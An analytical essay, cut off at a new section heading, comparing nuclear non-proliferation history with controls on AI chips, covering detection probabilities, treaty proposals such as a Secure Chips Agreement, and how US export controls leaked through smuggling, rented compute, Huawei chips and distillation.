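Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has a secret programme. It believes its agencies would have a 30% chance each year of discovering the programme if it existed. After three years, they have found nothing.

A real programme would escape discovery for three years with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. If there is no programme, the agencies are certain to find nothing, assuming that they never raise a false alarm. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives

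**(0.2 × 0.343) ÷ (0.2 × 0.343 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.08**

So three quiet years should reduce the suspicion from 20% to about 8%. But this depends heavily on the 30%, which is a guess. The table shows the results for other values.

| Chance of finding a real programme each year | Suspicion after 3 quiet years | Suspicion after 10 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 15% | 8% |
| 5% | 18% | 13% |
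| 0% | 20% | 20% |

If a government believes its agencies have a 30% chance each year of detecting a secret nuclear programme, but the true figure is 5%, it will have almost stopped worrying after ten years without finding one. It should still put the chance that a secret programme exists at about one in eight.

It is better to include this uncertainty in the estimate from the start. Suppose the government considers 30% and 5% equally likely to be the true annual chance of detection. Three years without a detection then reduce its suspicion only to 13%, and ten years reduce it to 7%, which is ten times the result of assuming 30%. The longer the agencies find nothing, the more this suggests that they are poor at detection.

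A 30% chance of discovery each year means that discovery takes a little over three years on average. In Kemp's cases, it took about six years for Iran's centrifuge programme and about sixteen for Libya's, so 30% looks too high for small enrichment programmes. The CIA's journal also lists the early construction of a reactor in Syria among the intelligence agencies' failures, although reactors are normally much easier to find. All these records would omit a programme that nobody ever discovered, and a forecast that it did not exist would still count as correct.

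The bottom row of the table is relevant to Iraq. If an analyst believes that a rival can hide everything, a search that finds nothing should not change the analyst's suspicion. Under the assumptions used here, it can never be a reason to raise that suspicion.

### A base rate for AI projects?

The best starting point for a forecast is usually a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable cases. It would be convenient to take one from the nuclear record and predict, for example, that American intelligence will be right about secret AI projects nine times in ten.

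That figure reflects what the agencies had to look for. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) attribute the low odds of undetected proliferation after the Cold War to the difficulty of getting fissile material and the visibility of the plants that make it. Monitors concentrate on the material because a weapon can be assembled in a small laboratory, which is much harder to observe. Allison and Herzog doubt that this advantage in detection will last even for nuclear weapons, because better manufacturing tools and AI may make programmes smaller, while detection has tended to improve only after a crisis. An AI training run produces no radioactive dust, though the data centre might be detectable in other ways.

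Monitors would also have less time to detect an AI training run than a nuclear programme. The estimates Miller scored normally covered the next ten years, and agencies that failed to find a nuclear programme one year could try again the next. A training run on 100,000 H100s may take only 29 days, and at a detection rate of 30% a year, monitors would have roughly a 3% chance of discovering it in that time. They would have longer to find the cluster while its owner was buying the chips or putting up the building, so most of their chances would come then.

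No international limit on AI training exists yet, so there are also no past violations to count. Any estimate of the chance of finding a forbidden AI project is therefore a guess, and the table shows how much depends on that guess.

The nuclear record is more useful as a guide to how analysts go wrong. Bollfrass's finding about imports is a reason to doubt that chip purchases would reveal a secret project. His finding about inspections suggests that intelligence agencies working without inspectors would do worse than the nuclear figures imply. The analysts of 1947 set aside good evidence of a large Soviet uranium programme because they were sure that the Soviet Union lacked the ore. Someone who forecasts a rival's AI progress from the number of chips it is thought to have could make the same mistake.

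## In what ways is an AI chip like enriched uranium, and in what ways not?

An AI chip corresponds to the centrifuge that enriches uranium, though writers on AI policy often compare it to the uranium itself. Sastry and colleagues work out the comparison in an appendix to their 2024 paper. Mines produce uranium ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into reactor fuel or weapon material. In AI, factories make chips, and data centres use them to train models that end up below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow and expensive, and monitors could in principle watch either. They note in a footnote that the chip does the processing and data is the material processed. A data centre therefore corresponds to an enrichment plant, and a trained model to enriched uranium.

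The IAEA tracks the uranium and plutonium themselves. The AI counterpart is a file of numbers, and an inspector who has found one copy cannot know that there isn't another. Proposals for controlling AI therefore tend to target the hardware instead.

### Supply, signature and counting

AI chips are extremely hard to make compared with centrifuges. Fifteen technical staff were enough for the British and American centrifuge programmes of 1960, but no team of that size could make an H100. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers, whereas some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. Concentrated supply therefore favours control of AI chips more than it favours control of nuclear technology.

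This concentration may not last. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University and Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations argue that Chinese companies have strong incentives to catch up, and that slightly less advanced expertise is already spreading. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expects the concentration to persist, because the leading companies took decades and trillions of dollars to build their position. He is probably right about the best chips, but a state may not need those. Pakistan enriched the uranium for its first bomb with inferior centrifuges. A developer with slower chips can use more of them or run them for longer, though this uses more electricity.

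Chips emit no radiation, so a crate of them is harder for customs officers to detect than a shipment of plutonium. Dust from an enrichment plant can reveal undeclared work, but dust from a data centre cannot show what its owner computed. A frontier data centre should, however, be much easier to find than a centrifuge plant, because it uses so much more power. Kemp's centrifuge plant for one bomb a year could run on a single diesel generator, while Belfield thinks that a training run in 2030 could require 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Whether the visibility of large data centres outweighs the difficulty of detecting chips depends on how small a cluster a rule has to catch.

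Chips are easier to count than nuclear material because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers. Estimates of Russia's weapon plutonium, by contrast, have a margin of error of 8 tonnes. But counting chips is less useful for detecting misuse. The uranium that goes into a plant has to come out as product or waste, or stay in the pipes, so an inspector can look for a shortfall. Plutonium also carries traces of its history, which is how the IAEA learned in 1992 that North Korea's declaration was false. A forbidden training run uses up no chips and leaves no such traces in them, so an inspector would depend on whatever records survive. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, without an independent technical way to check them.

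### Civilian users and private owners

Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the comparison "stupid" in a talk at Stanford. He said that a billion people have Nvidia graphics processors and that he recommends them to his own family, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*.

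Neither Huang nor Amodei describes the disputed goods very well. Most of the billion people Huang cites own graphics cards in ordinary computers, which nobody proposes to treat like uranium. Belfield repeats an estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Amodei compares chips to finished weapons, but on the mapping that Sastry and colleagues use, selling chips is closer to selling centrifuges, as A. Q. Khan did to North Korea. That would still be a serious charge, but a buyer of centrifuges has a lot left to do before it has a weapon.

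Huang is right that civilian demand makes chips harder to control. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and governments can keep track of uranium without monitoring electricity users. Civilian AI customers use the controlled chips themselves, often through a cloud provider. Inspectors can also distinguish reactor fuel from weapon material by measuring its enrichment, which is 5% for the fuel and 90% for the weapon material. Sastry and colleagues concede that a highly capable model has a much wider range of possible uses than enriched uranium does. The same chips, and often the same model, can help with drug research or with making a nerve agent.

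Private ownership makes AI harder for governments to control in some ways and easier in others. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. They conclude that governments cannot restrict AI as they restricted the bomb, because they have no monopoly on the chips, the talent or the know-how. But a government has powers over companies on its territory that the IAEA never had over North Korea. It can license them, demand their records and fine them. Belfield thinks a registry of advanced chips could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

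A treaty is harder to agree on when private companies own the chips. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. AI companies would have the same worry about inspectors in their data centres.

### Chips age and uranium does not

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years and uranium-235 about 700 million, so a state that has made weapon material can keep it through decades of sanctions. Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because newer generations overtake them within months or years. A company that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying, so suppliers can still harm it by cutting it off after it has bought many chips.

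The ageing of chips helps controls only for some purposes. An old chip does just as many calculations per second as when it was new. If the aim is to keep a rival from matching the best models, ageing helps, because the best models keep improving while the rival is left with the same chips. If the aim is to stop anyone from training a model above some fixed level of danger, ageing does not help. Better algorithms lower the compute needed to reach that level, so an old stock of chips becomes more useful every year. Supporters of chip controls often have both aims, and the analogy with uranium makes the difference easy to miss, because a bomb that worked in 1960 would be just as dangerous now.

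### A copied model needs no enrichment plant

Soviet spies stole the design of the bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium. Knowledge of bomb design has since spread much further without leading to many more bombs. A trained model's weights are different, because whoever copies them has the finished product. Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel to this and consider it a significant limit on their own analogy. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a person with moderate expertise could use released weights without owning the cluster that produced them.

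A copied model may also lose its developer's safety measures. Klyman and Piliero point out that anyone who can fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on new data, can cheaply remove its guardrails. They accept that limits on compute could determine who builds the most advanced models, but they think that once such a model exists, preventing its spread or misuse will be nearly impossible.

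"Next to impossible" fits a model whose developer publishes the weights. But a developer can keep the weights secret, and stealing them takes some skill. A thief also needs chips to run the model. A few may be enough for one copy, but running thousands of copies at once, or training a successor, takes a large data centre. Chip controls can therefore limit how much a thief can do with a stolen model, but they offer little protection against a harm that a single copy could help someone cause, such as the design of a pathogen.

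Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments should protect weights and set up controls before dangerous models become widely available. Most nuclear controls came after a shock. Suppliers tightened their rules after India's test in 1974 and again after the discovery of Iraq's programme. These late rules were still useful because each new state had to make or buy its own nuclear material. Once a dangerous model has leaked, however, new rules can only affect later models.

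### No explosion to mark the date

The Soviet nuclear test of August 1949 showed American analysts that they had been wrong about the Soviet bomb programme for three years. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, lists fissile material, delivery systems and nuclear tests as things outsiders can track. AI development, by contrast, produces weights, code and a user interface. A developer who has trained a much stronger model can keep it secret, and outsiders may learn what it can do only when the owner releases it or uses it against them. Even the developer often finds out what a model can do only after training it.

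As a result, a treaty on AI would have no obvious event on which to base its definitions. The NPT could define nuclear-weapon states by their past explosions, but an AI agreement would have to use something like a compute threshold, which is only a proxy for the capability that worries governments. Forecasters would also be slower to discover their mistakes. American agencies were wrong about the Soviet bomb but found out within weeks of the test, whereas an agency could underestimate a rival's AI for years.

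Israel is a partial exception in nuclear history because it has never openly tested a weapon. Outsiders' long uncertainty about its nuclear capability may be a better guide to AI than India's announcement of its tests in May 1998.

### The case against the nuclear model

Kahn and Horowitz argue in AI Frontiers that the non-proliferation system is essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. Plutonium and enriched uranium met that condition, but in their view nothing in AI does. They add that openly available models may be good enough for most businesses, criminals and armed forces. If so, the few companies at the frontier are the wrong target for controls, because most of the activity that matters involves less advanced models.

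The point about open models is strong, but the nuclear cartel was looser than the argument implies. The Soviet Union found its own uranium ore, and most of the states in Kemp's study designed their own centrifuges. The cartel delayed some programmes and failed to stop others, and export controls on chips could be worth having even if they do no better.

Kahn and Horowitz also argue that nuclear weapons have binary value, since even one crude bomb transforms a state's position, while AI becomes more useful by degrees. They allow that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might be an exception, but regard it as unproven. The distinction seems broadly right, but it also partly supports controls. If every improvement in AI is worth something, then keeping a rival a year behind is worth something too, and Kahn and Horowitz accept that export controls can buy time. The distinction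 does weaken the case for a treaty, because no single step by one state would alarm all the others at once.

Klyman and Piliero see the decisive difference as the "hard lines" between peaceful and military use of nuclear technology. A country can run reactors on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium. Nearly fifty countries have nuclear agreements with the United States that aim to prevent proliferation. AI has no equivalent line that a buyer could promise not to cross. Klyman and Piliero would rather limit conduct, and they suggest borrowing from the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave notice of dangerous naval manoeuvres. Governments could give similar notice of large training runs.

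The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, disputes that there is a hard line between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she writes that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line was, and that it was the result of political, legal and technical negotiation. The cases of India, which called its nuclear explosion "peaceful", and North Korea, which called its reprocessing plant a "radiochemical laboratory", support her. Reprocessing also recovers plutonium for civilian reactor fuel, although Klyman and Piliero describe it as having no peaceful purpose.

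Röhrlich also finds it too simple to say that Hiroshima shocked governments into stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. It took more than a decade to set up the first international nuclear authority, and several people involved in early nuclear policy did not believe that anyone could prevent proliferation. Uranium negotiators could at least argue over an enrichment percentage, and her argument does not show that negotiators could draw an equally useful line for AI.

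Vermeer's RAND study is less categorical, because its conclusion depends on how AI develops. It compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer thinks something like the nuclear system could suit AI if AI poses grave risks that governments agree on, takes great resources to build, and depends on physical goods that governments can monitor. If dangerous models instead become easy to make on ordinary computers, he warns that governments should not adopt controls like those the United States once placed on encryption. Determined foreign users got strong encryption anyway, American software companies lost sales, and the weakened versions made for export left security holes that lasted for decades.

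Current AI seems to partly meet Vermeer's conditions. Training a frontier model takes enormous resources and physical chips, as a bomb takes fissile material, but a finished model can be copied and shared like encryption software. His study therefore gives some support to controlling chips, and much less to plans that depend on restricting access to published weights.

### What can a poor match teach?

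Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. She argues that many of these uses do not require the technologies to be closely alike, although critics often reject the comparison because of their differences. Researchers can use concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence and stability, to say precisely how competition over AI is different. They can also take warnings from failures such as the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and a rival might suspect the same of a plan for AI. Old proposals for an international monopoly on dangerous nuclear work also make it easier to discuss similarly radical ideas today.

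Hatz adds that the differences can also be instructive, since it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is true, but most of that lesson comes from knowing about AI. Someone must already know that weights can be copied to see why counting material would not be enough. People designing rules for chips can use the nuclear case as a checklist of questions they might otherwise forget, such as what an inspector could measure after the fact.

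The review provides less evidence on whether the analogy leads to better policy than other analogies would. Hatz left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, so her sample consists largely of works by researchers who already thought nuclear history was worth studying. Making a radical idea easier to discuss also doesn't show that it would work.

The dispute continued into the autumn of 2026. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) argued that efforts to verify limits on AI could benefit from the long history of nuclear verification. Five days later, *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argued that nuclear analogies were misdirecting AI policy. In an October podcast, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argued that governing AI at home was more urgent than building international frameworks.

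### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is the most detailed proposal based on the similarity between AI chips and enriched uranium. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that an International AI Agency had not found compliant with its safety and security standards. He models this rule on the article of the NPT that makes nuclear exports conditional on IAEA safeguards. Governments would begin with serial numbers and a registry, then introduce random audits, and later require security features inside the chips. A noncompliant state could regain access by correcting the problem.

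In practice, Belfield's agreement looks more like the Nuclear Suppliers Group than the NPT. Most NPT members promise never to have nuclear weapons, while members of Belfield's agreement could train frontier models if they accepted oversight. The Suppliers Group similarly eventually made its members' sales conditional on safeguards.

The proposal relies mainly on concentrated supply. Belfield notes that only the few governments that host the chip industry would have to take an active part. The proposal also relies on chips being countable, so that they can be registered, and on chips ageing, because a state with a lasting stockpile could ignore a refusal to sell it more. Belfield also assumes that better models will keep requiring more compute, and says the case for the proposal would be much weaker if they did not. Chips don't emit radiation as uranium does, but this hardly matters to a scheme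 that tracks them from the factory onwards, unless they go missing.

Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and divide states into haves and have-nots, and that it might antagonise China. The last problem is the most serious. He expects the agency would probably start without China, which designs and makes its own AI chips. The agreement would then be weakest against the state that current export controls mainly target, much as the NPT never bound India. It would have more influence over large importers without a chip industry, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

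The other weak point is that models can be copied, so a state could steal a frontier model and get round the agreement without importing any chips for training. Belfield wants stricter security at AI companies and chips with features that make theft harder. When he wrote, no company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The hardware is not ready either. Ansari rates twenty proposed mechanisms and finds that those most needed to verify a treaty, such as meters inside the chip, are the least developed.

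Other proposals rely on different properties. The table applies the same test to three that Hatz describes.

| Proposal | Main idea | Property it relies on | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | Only states that meet agreed standards may import advanced chips | Concentrated supply, countable chips, ageing stock | Good chips from non-members; stolen weights |
| Chips for Peace | Members regulate AI at home, share its benefits and withhold key inputs from outsiders | Concentrated supply | Good chips from non-members; stolen weights |
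| NPT+ | A few states have advanced AI, under agreed norms of use, and share the benefits | A small number of capable states | Stolen or published weights |
| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | States deter a rival's bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects | Data centres that rivals can find and reach | Hidden or dispersed clusters |

Of the four proposals, only sabotage could still work after the present chip monopolies end, because it depends on where the chips are rather than who sold them. It also carries by far the greatest risk of war, since a government that misjudged a rival's progress might attack a data centre to stop a model that did not exist.

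## How do controls on AI chips leak?

The most important controls on AI chips today are American export rules aimed at China. Chinese developers have got round them by smuggling chips, renting chips in other countries, using chips made in China, and training on the outputs of American models.

### The rules in December 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues the export licences and normally refuses them for the fastest chips. In January 2026 it agreed to consider applications case by case for a middle tier that includes Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the applicant must certify that American buyers will not face a shortage, have a third party in the United States test the chips, and check who the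 customer is and who might use the chips remotely.

The rules also cover Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, though for a year this was unclear. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme issued by the Biden administration four months earlier. Chinese companies with operations in places such as Malaysia may then have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, without licences, according to Reuters reporting cited by Quartz (2026). In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the bureau stated that a company headquartered in China needs a licence wherever it operates (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). A spokesperson said this had been the rule since 2023. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it is unclear how many chips were bought this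 way, and that data centres could keep using them.

The latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, deals mainly with rented computing. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The bureau thinks buyers in these countries are unusually likely to pass chips on. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made in foreign factories.

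### Smuggled chips

In March 2026 the US Justice Department announced a case involving $2.5 billion of smuggled chips. According to AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*, the chairman of the House committee on China said it would be the largest export control violation in American history. In July Taiwan detained an Nvidia employee on suspicion of falsifying documents, Tom's Hardware reported in *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*.

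Chips can also leak through what look like ordinary sales. Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, reportedly made $12 billion of deals with Nvidia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) says some of the chips may have gone to China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department. On 23 November, after leaks made the affair public, the department added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian organisations to its Entity List, which names foreign buyers that need a licence for American goods.

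Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress on 1 December that the company had broken no trade laws. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary in Fortune, puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips now in Chinese hands at $10 billion.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a more detailed estimate, starting from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. The same customs category includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. But the Malaysian and Indonesian shipments averaged $350,000 to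 $450,000 a unit, far more than an ordinary server costs. Licensed H200s do not easily explain these shipments either, because the January rule covers exports from the United States.

Nanos and colleagues estimate this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. That would buy 27,500 servers at $400,000 each. If every server held eight Blackwell chips, a common configuration, and each chip did the work of 2.5 H100s, that would be 27,500 × 8 × 2.5 = 550,000 H100-equivalents. This is a rough estimate, since some of the money was spent on ordinary servers and some chips travel by other routes.

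Nanos and colleagues use private data to estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. They believe the largest source is re-export from the United States. Outsiders cannot easily check the higher figure because SemiAnalysis sells the data, but the customs statistics are public and hard to explain without a lot of smuggling.

Smuggling is the leak with the closest nuclear parallel. Like A. Q. Khan's customers, the buyers rely on middlemen in third countries, and in both cases officials knew of suspicious deals well before they acted. But Khan's customers received parts and drawings and then spent years trying to make a plant work, whereas a smuggled AI server works as soon as somebody connects it. A developer that wants to match the leading American companies also needs hundreds of thousands of chips, while North Korea's first known enrichment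 hall held 2,000 centrifuges. Investigators therefore have many more chances to intercept a shipment, but they have to find the illegal ones in an enormous legal trade.

### Rented chips

Chinese developers can also leave the chips abroad and use them over the internet. Data centres in Malaysia have become a key source of Nvidia computing for China's leading AI companies, according to Wall Street Journal reporting discussed in Parekh's *AI: Threading the US/China Needle* (2026). Parekh argues that this was mostly a system the American government had chosen. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of South China Morning Post figures, puts Chinese remote access to foreign computing at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. The forecast was for 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but it came out three weeks before the United States announced its new rule.

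Renting out a computer may not count as an export, since no goods cross a border, and Tom's Hardware reported in August that there were doubts about the Commerce Department's authority to restrict it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), regulates the chips instead. Anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre abroad needs a licence if they know the data centre will supply a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that already has its chips also needs a licence if it later takes on such a customer.

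Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which makes 16,000 units, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s perform 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second and would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, which is too slow to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

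The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one, so a Chinese company might stay below it by renting 700 H100s at each of many unconnected sites. It could not easily train one large model that way, but it could run finished models or do smaller experiments. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show shoppers and social media users. These can run on the same chips as a language model, so somebody has to check what the tenant is doing. The rule leaves out at least one large route, as Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, which Nanos and colleagues point out.

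Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Companies already appear to be reacting. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, that banks suspended loans for related projects, and that some operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. If these reports are right, the rule has made the rental business much riskier before the bureau has had to enforce it.

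Renting chips has no close nuclear counterpart, because the user never holds the controlled item. Perhaps the nearest is the common practice of paying a foreign plant to enrich uranium for a power reactor. But the plant's operator knows how far it has enriched the uranium, and the product leaves as cargo that inspectors can measure. A cloud provider may know very little about what its customer is training, and the customer can download the finished weights. Renting does let the controlling government order a data centre to cut off a customer, whereas nobody could switch off Khan's centrifuges once they were in Iran. However, the customer keeps any model it has already trained and copied.

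### Chips made in China

Huawei is China's biggest developer of AI chips. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines how much computing the company can put in one place. Cottier and Bye, who work with the research group Epoch AI, studied satellite images of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the number and size of a building's cooling units indicate how much power the equipment inside can draw. The researchers left out one part of the campus because it had too little cooling for powerful AI chips. The four remaining buildings had a capacity of 286 megawatts, and three appeared to be running.

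Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales over time to infer which chips would fill the buildings. They estimate that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs are in operation. Since a 910C has roughly three-quarters of the performance of an H100, that comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity. They expect Horinger to remain far behind it until at least 2028.

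Cottier and Bye cite an estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026. At 0.76 H100-equivalents each, these amount to about 690,000 H100-equivalents, or some 60% of what Colossus 2 alone contains, so the gap does not come from Huawei spreading its chips over many sites. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Huawei's total output of computing power at about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. They expect large improvements by 2030 but think Huawei is unlikely to catch up, because export controls restrict the main ways it could expand.

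When a country makes its own chips, customs officers have no finished product to intercept, as with the home-built centrifuges in Kemp's study. But advanced chips are harder to make. A small team could design a centrifuge, while Huawei, a huge company, remains far behind after four years of controls. A state that wanted a few bombs also needed only a centrifuge that worked, whereas Chinese AI developers have to compete with companies whose chips keep getting better. Huawei also doesn't need to hide its work, and it presents its plans for future chips at its own annual conference.

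### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer benefit from American chips without using them directly. The developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer still needs chips, but avoids some of the computing and much of the trial and error that went into the stronger model.

American concern grew in the summer of 2026 after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with published weights. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) writes that the release forced a year of postponed policy arguments into the open at once. Parekh reports in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026) that in November the American government and AI companies moved to block distillation, smuggling and rental at the same time. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic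 restrict customers' use of it to build competing models.

Parekh names three American sources that kept Chinese developers close to the frontier: smuggled Nvidia chips, rented Nvidia chips and the outputs of American models. Training on those outputs, known as distillation, can hardly be the whole explanation, because a developer also needs capable engineers and a large cluster of its own to make good use of them.

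The nearest nuclear parallel to distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, is Soviet espionage in the Manhattan Project. Both helped people whose own work was already advanced. But stolen bomb designs didn't supply plutonium, whereas training on a model's outputs transfers some of its ability. Distillers also don't need spies, because American developers sell their models' answers to the public. Export licences don't prevent this, so the AI companies themselves have to work out which of their heavy users are training a rival.

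### What have the controls achieved?

Despite the leaks, China has much less computing power than the United States. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, Dan Wang put the American advantage at roughly seven to one and the lead of American models at six to nine months. Export controls explain only part of the gap. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that Chinese developers lacked capital as well as chips. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Even without the controls, Chinese companies could not afford as many chips as their American rivals.

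Chinese developers do seem to be short of computing power. Chan told the committee that limited access to computing constrains them, especially start-ups. Parekh cites a report in The Information that Chinese AI companies face a "dire future" as the United States tightens access to chips and models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months. Parekh estimates that the American lead was three to six months before the November measures and also expects it to grow to nine.

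However, the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes a 2026 Stanford study that found China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead" in model performance. A lead of several months is compatible with a small difference on benchmarks, but it is still striking that seven times the computing power has produced so little. Distillation and better algorithms may explain some of this, and Chinese developers were also using smuggled and rented American chips. Their models are therefore good evidence against the controls as the United States has enforced them so far, but weaker evidence about what stricter controls would do.

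A more basic objection, made by Jensen Huang and others, is that tighter controls push China to become self-reliant and speed up its chip production. They argue that the United States would do better to keep China dependent on American chips. Huawei has become more important even though President Trump tried to cripple it in his first term. Parekh notes that the New York Times now describes the company as central to China's AI effort.

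But Beijing is trying to do without American chips, as Rhodium Group notes, so it may not let China become dependent on them, however many Nvidia offers. Extra demand would also do little to help Huawei if its main problem is making enough chips, as Somala and Bye's analysis suggests. The objection is stronger over a longer period, because a guaranteed home market gives Chinese companies the money and the incentive to solve their manufacturing problems. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead, and recommends combining narrower restrictions with sustained investment in the United States.

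### The choice facing Washington

Rhodium Group's December analysis connects the dispute to a disagreement about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build the next generation of AI. Anthropic and others who favour strict controls argue that if fully automated AI research would give the first country to achieve it a decisive lead, even a short delay to China is valuable. They add that the United States can slow its own development for safety only if China slows down too. Huang's side expects more gradual effects and so sees less reason to give up the Chinese market.

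Rhodium models two policies. In the first, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips, but only through the largest American cloud companies. In the second, his administration and Congress strictly enforce the controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraw the H200 licences. The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms.

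| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

These figures help test the claim that denial backfires. Suppose, as is most favourable to Huang's argument, that strict enforcement made Chinese production grow fast and that the rental deal would have kept it slow. The American advantage in 2030 would then be five to one under either policy, and in 2027 it would have been larger under strict enforcement. However, the comparison stops at 2030, when China would have a much stronger chip industry under strict enforcement than under the deal. It also leaves out the revenue that American companies would lose and any retaliation from Beijing.

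Rhodium Group thinks the administration will most likely mix the two policies inconsistently, because fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House will keep it from committing to either. It argues that both policies first require the United States to close the routes for smuggling and unregulated rental. Officials could use the November rule for either policy, since they will decide on data centres' applications case by case. They could refuse nearly all of them, or approve those from American cloud companies, which would have much the same effect as the rental deal.

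## Could a state hide a computing cluster large enough to matter?

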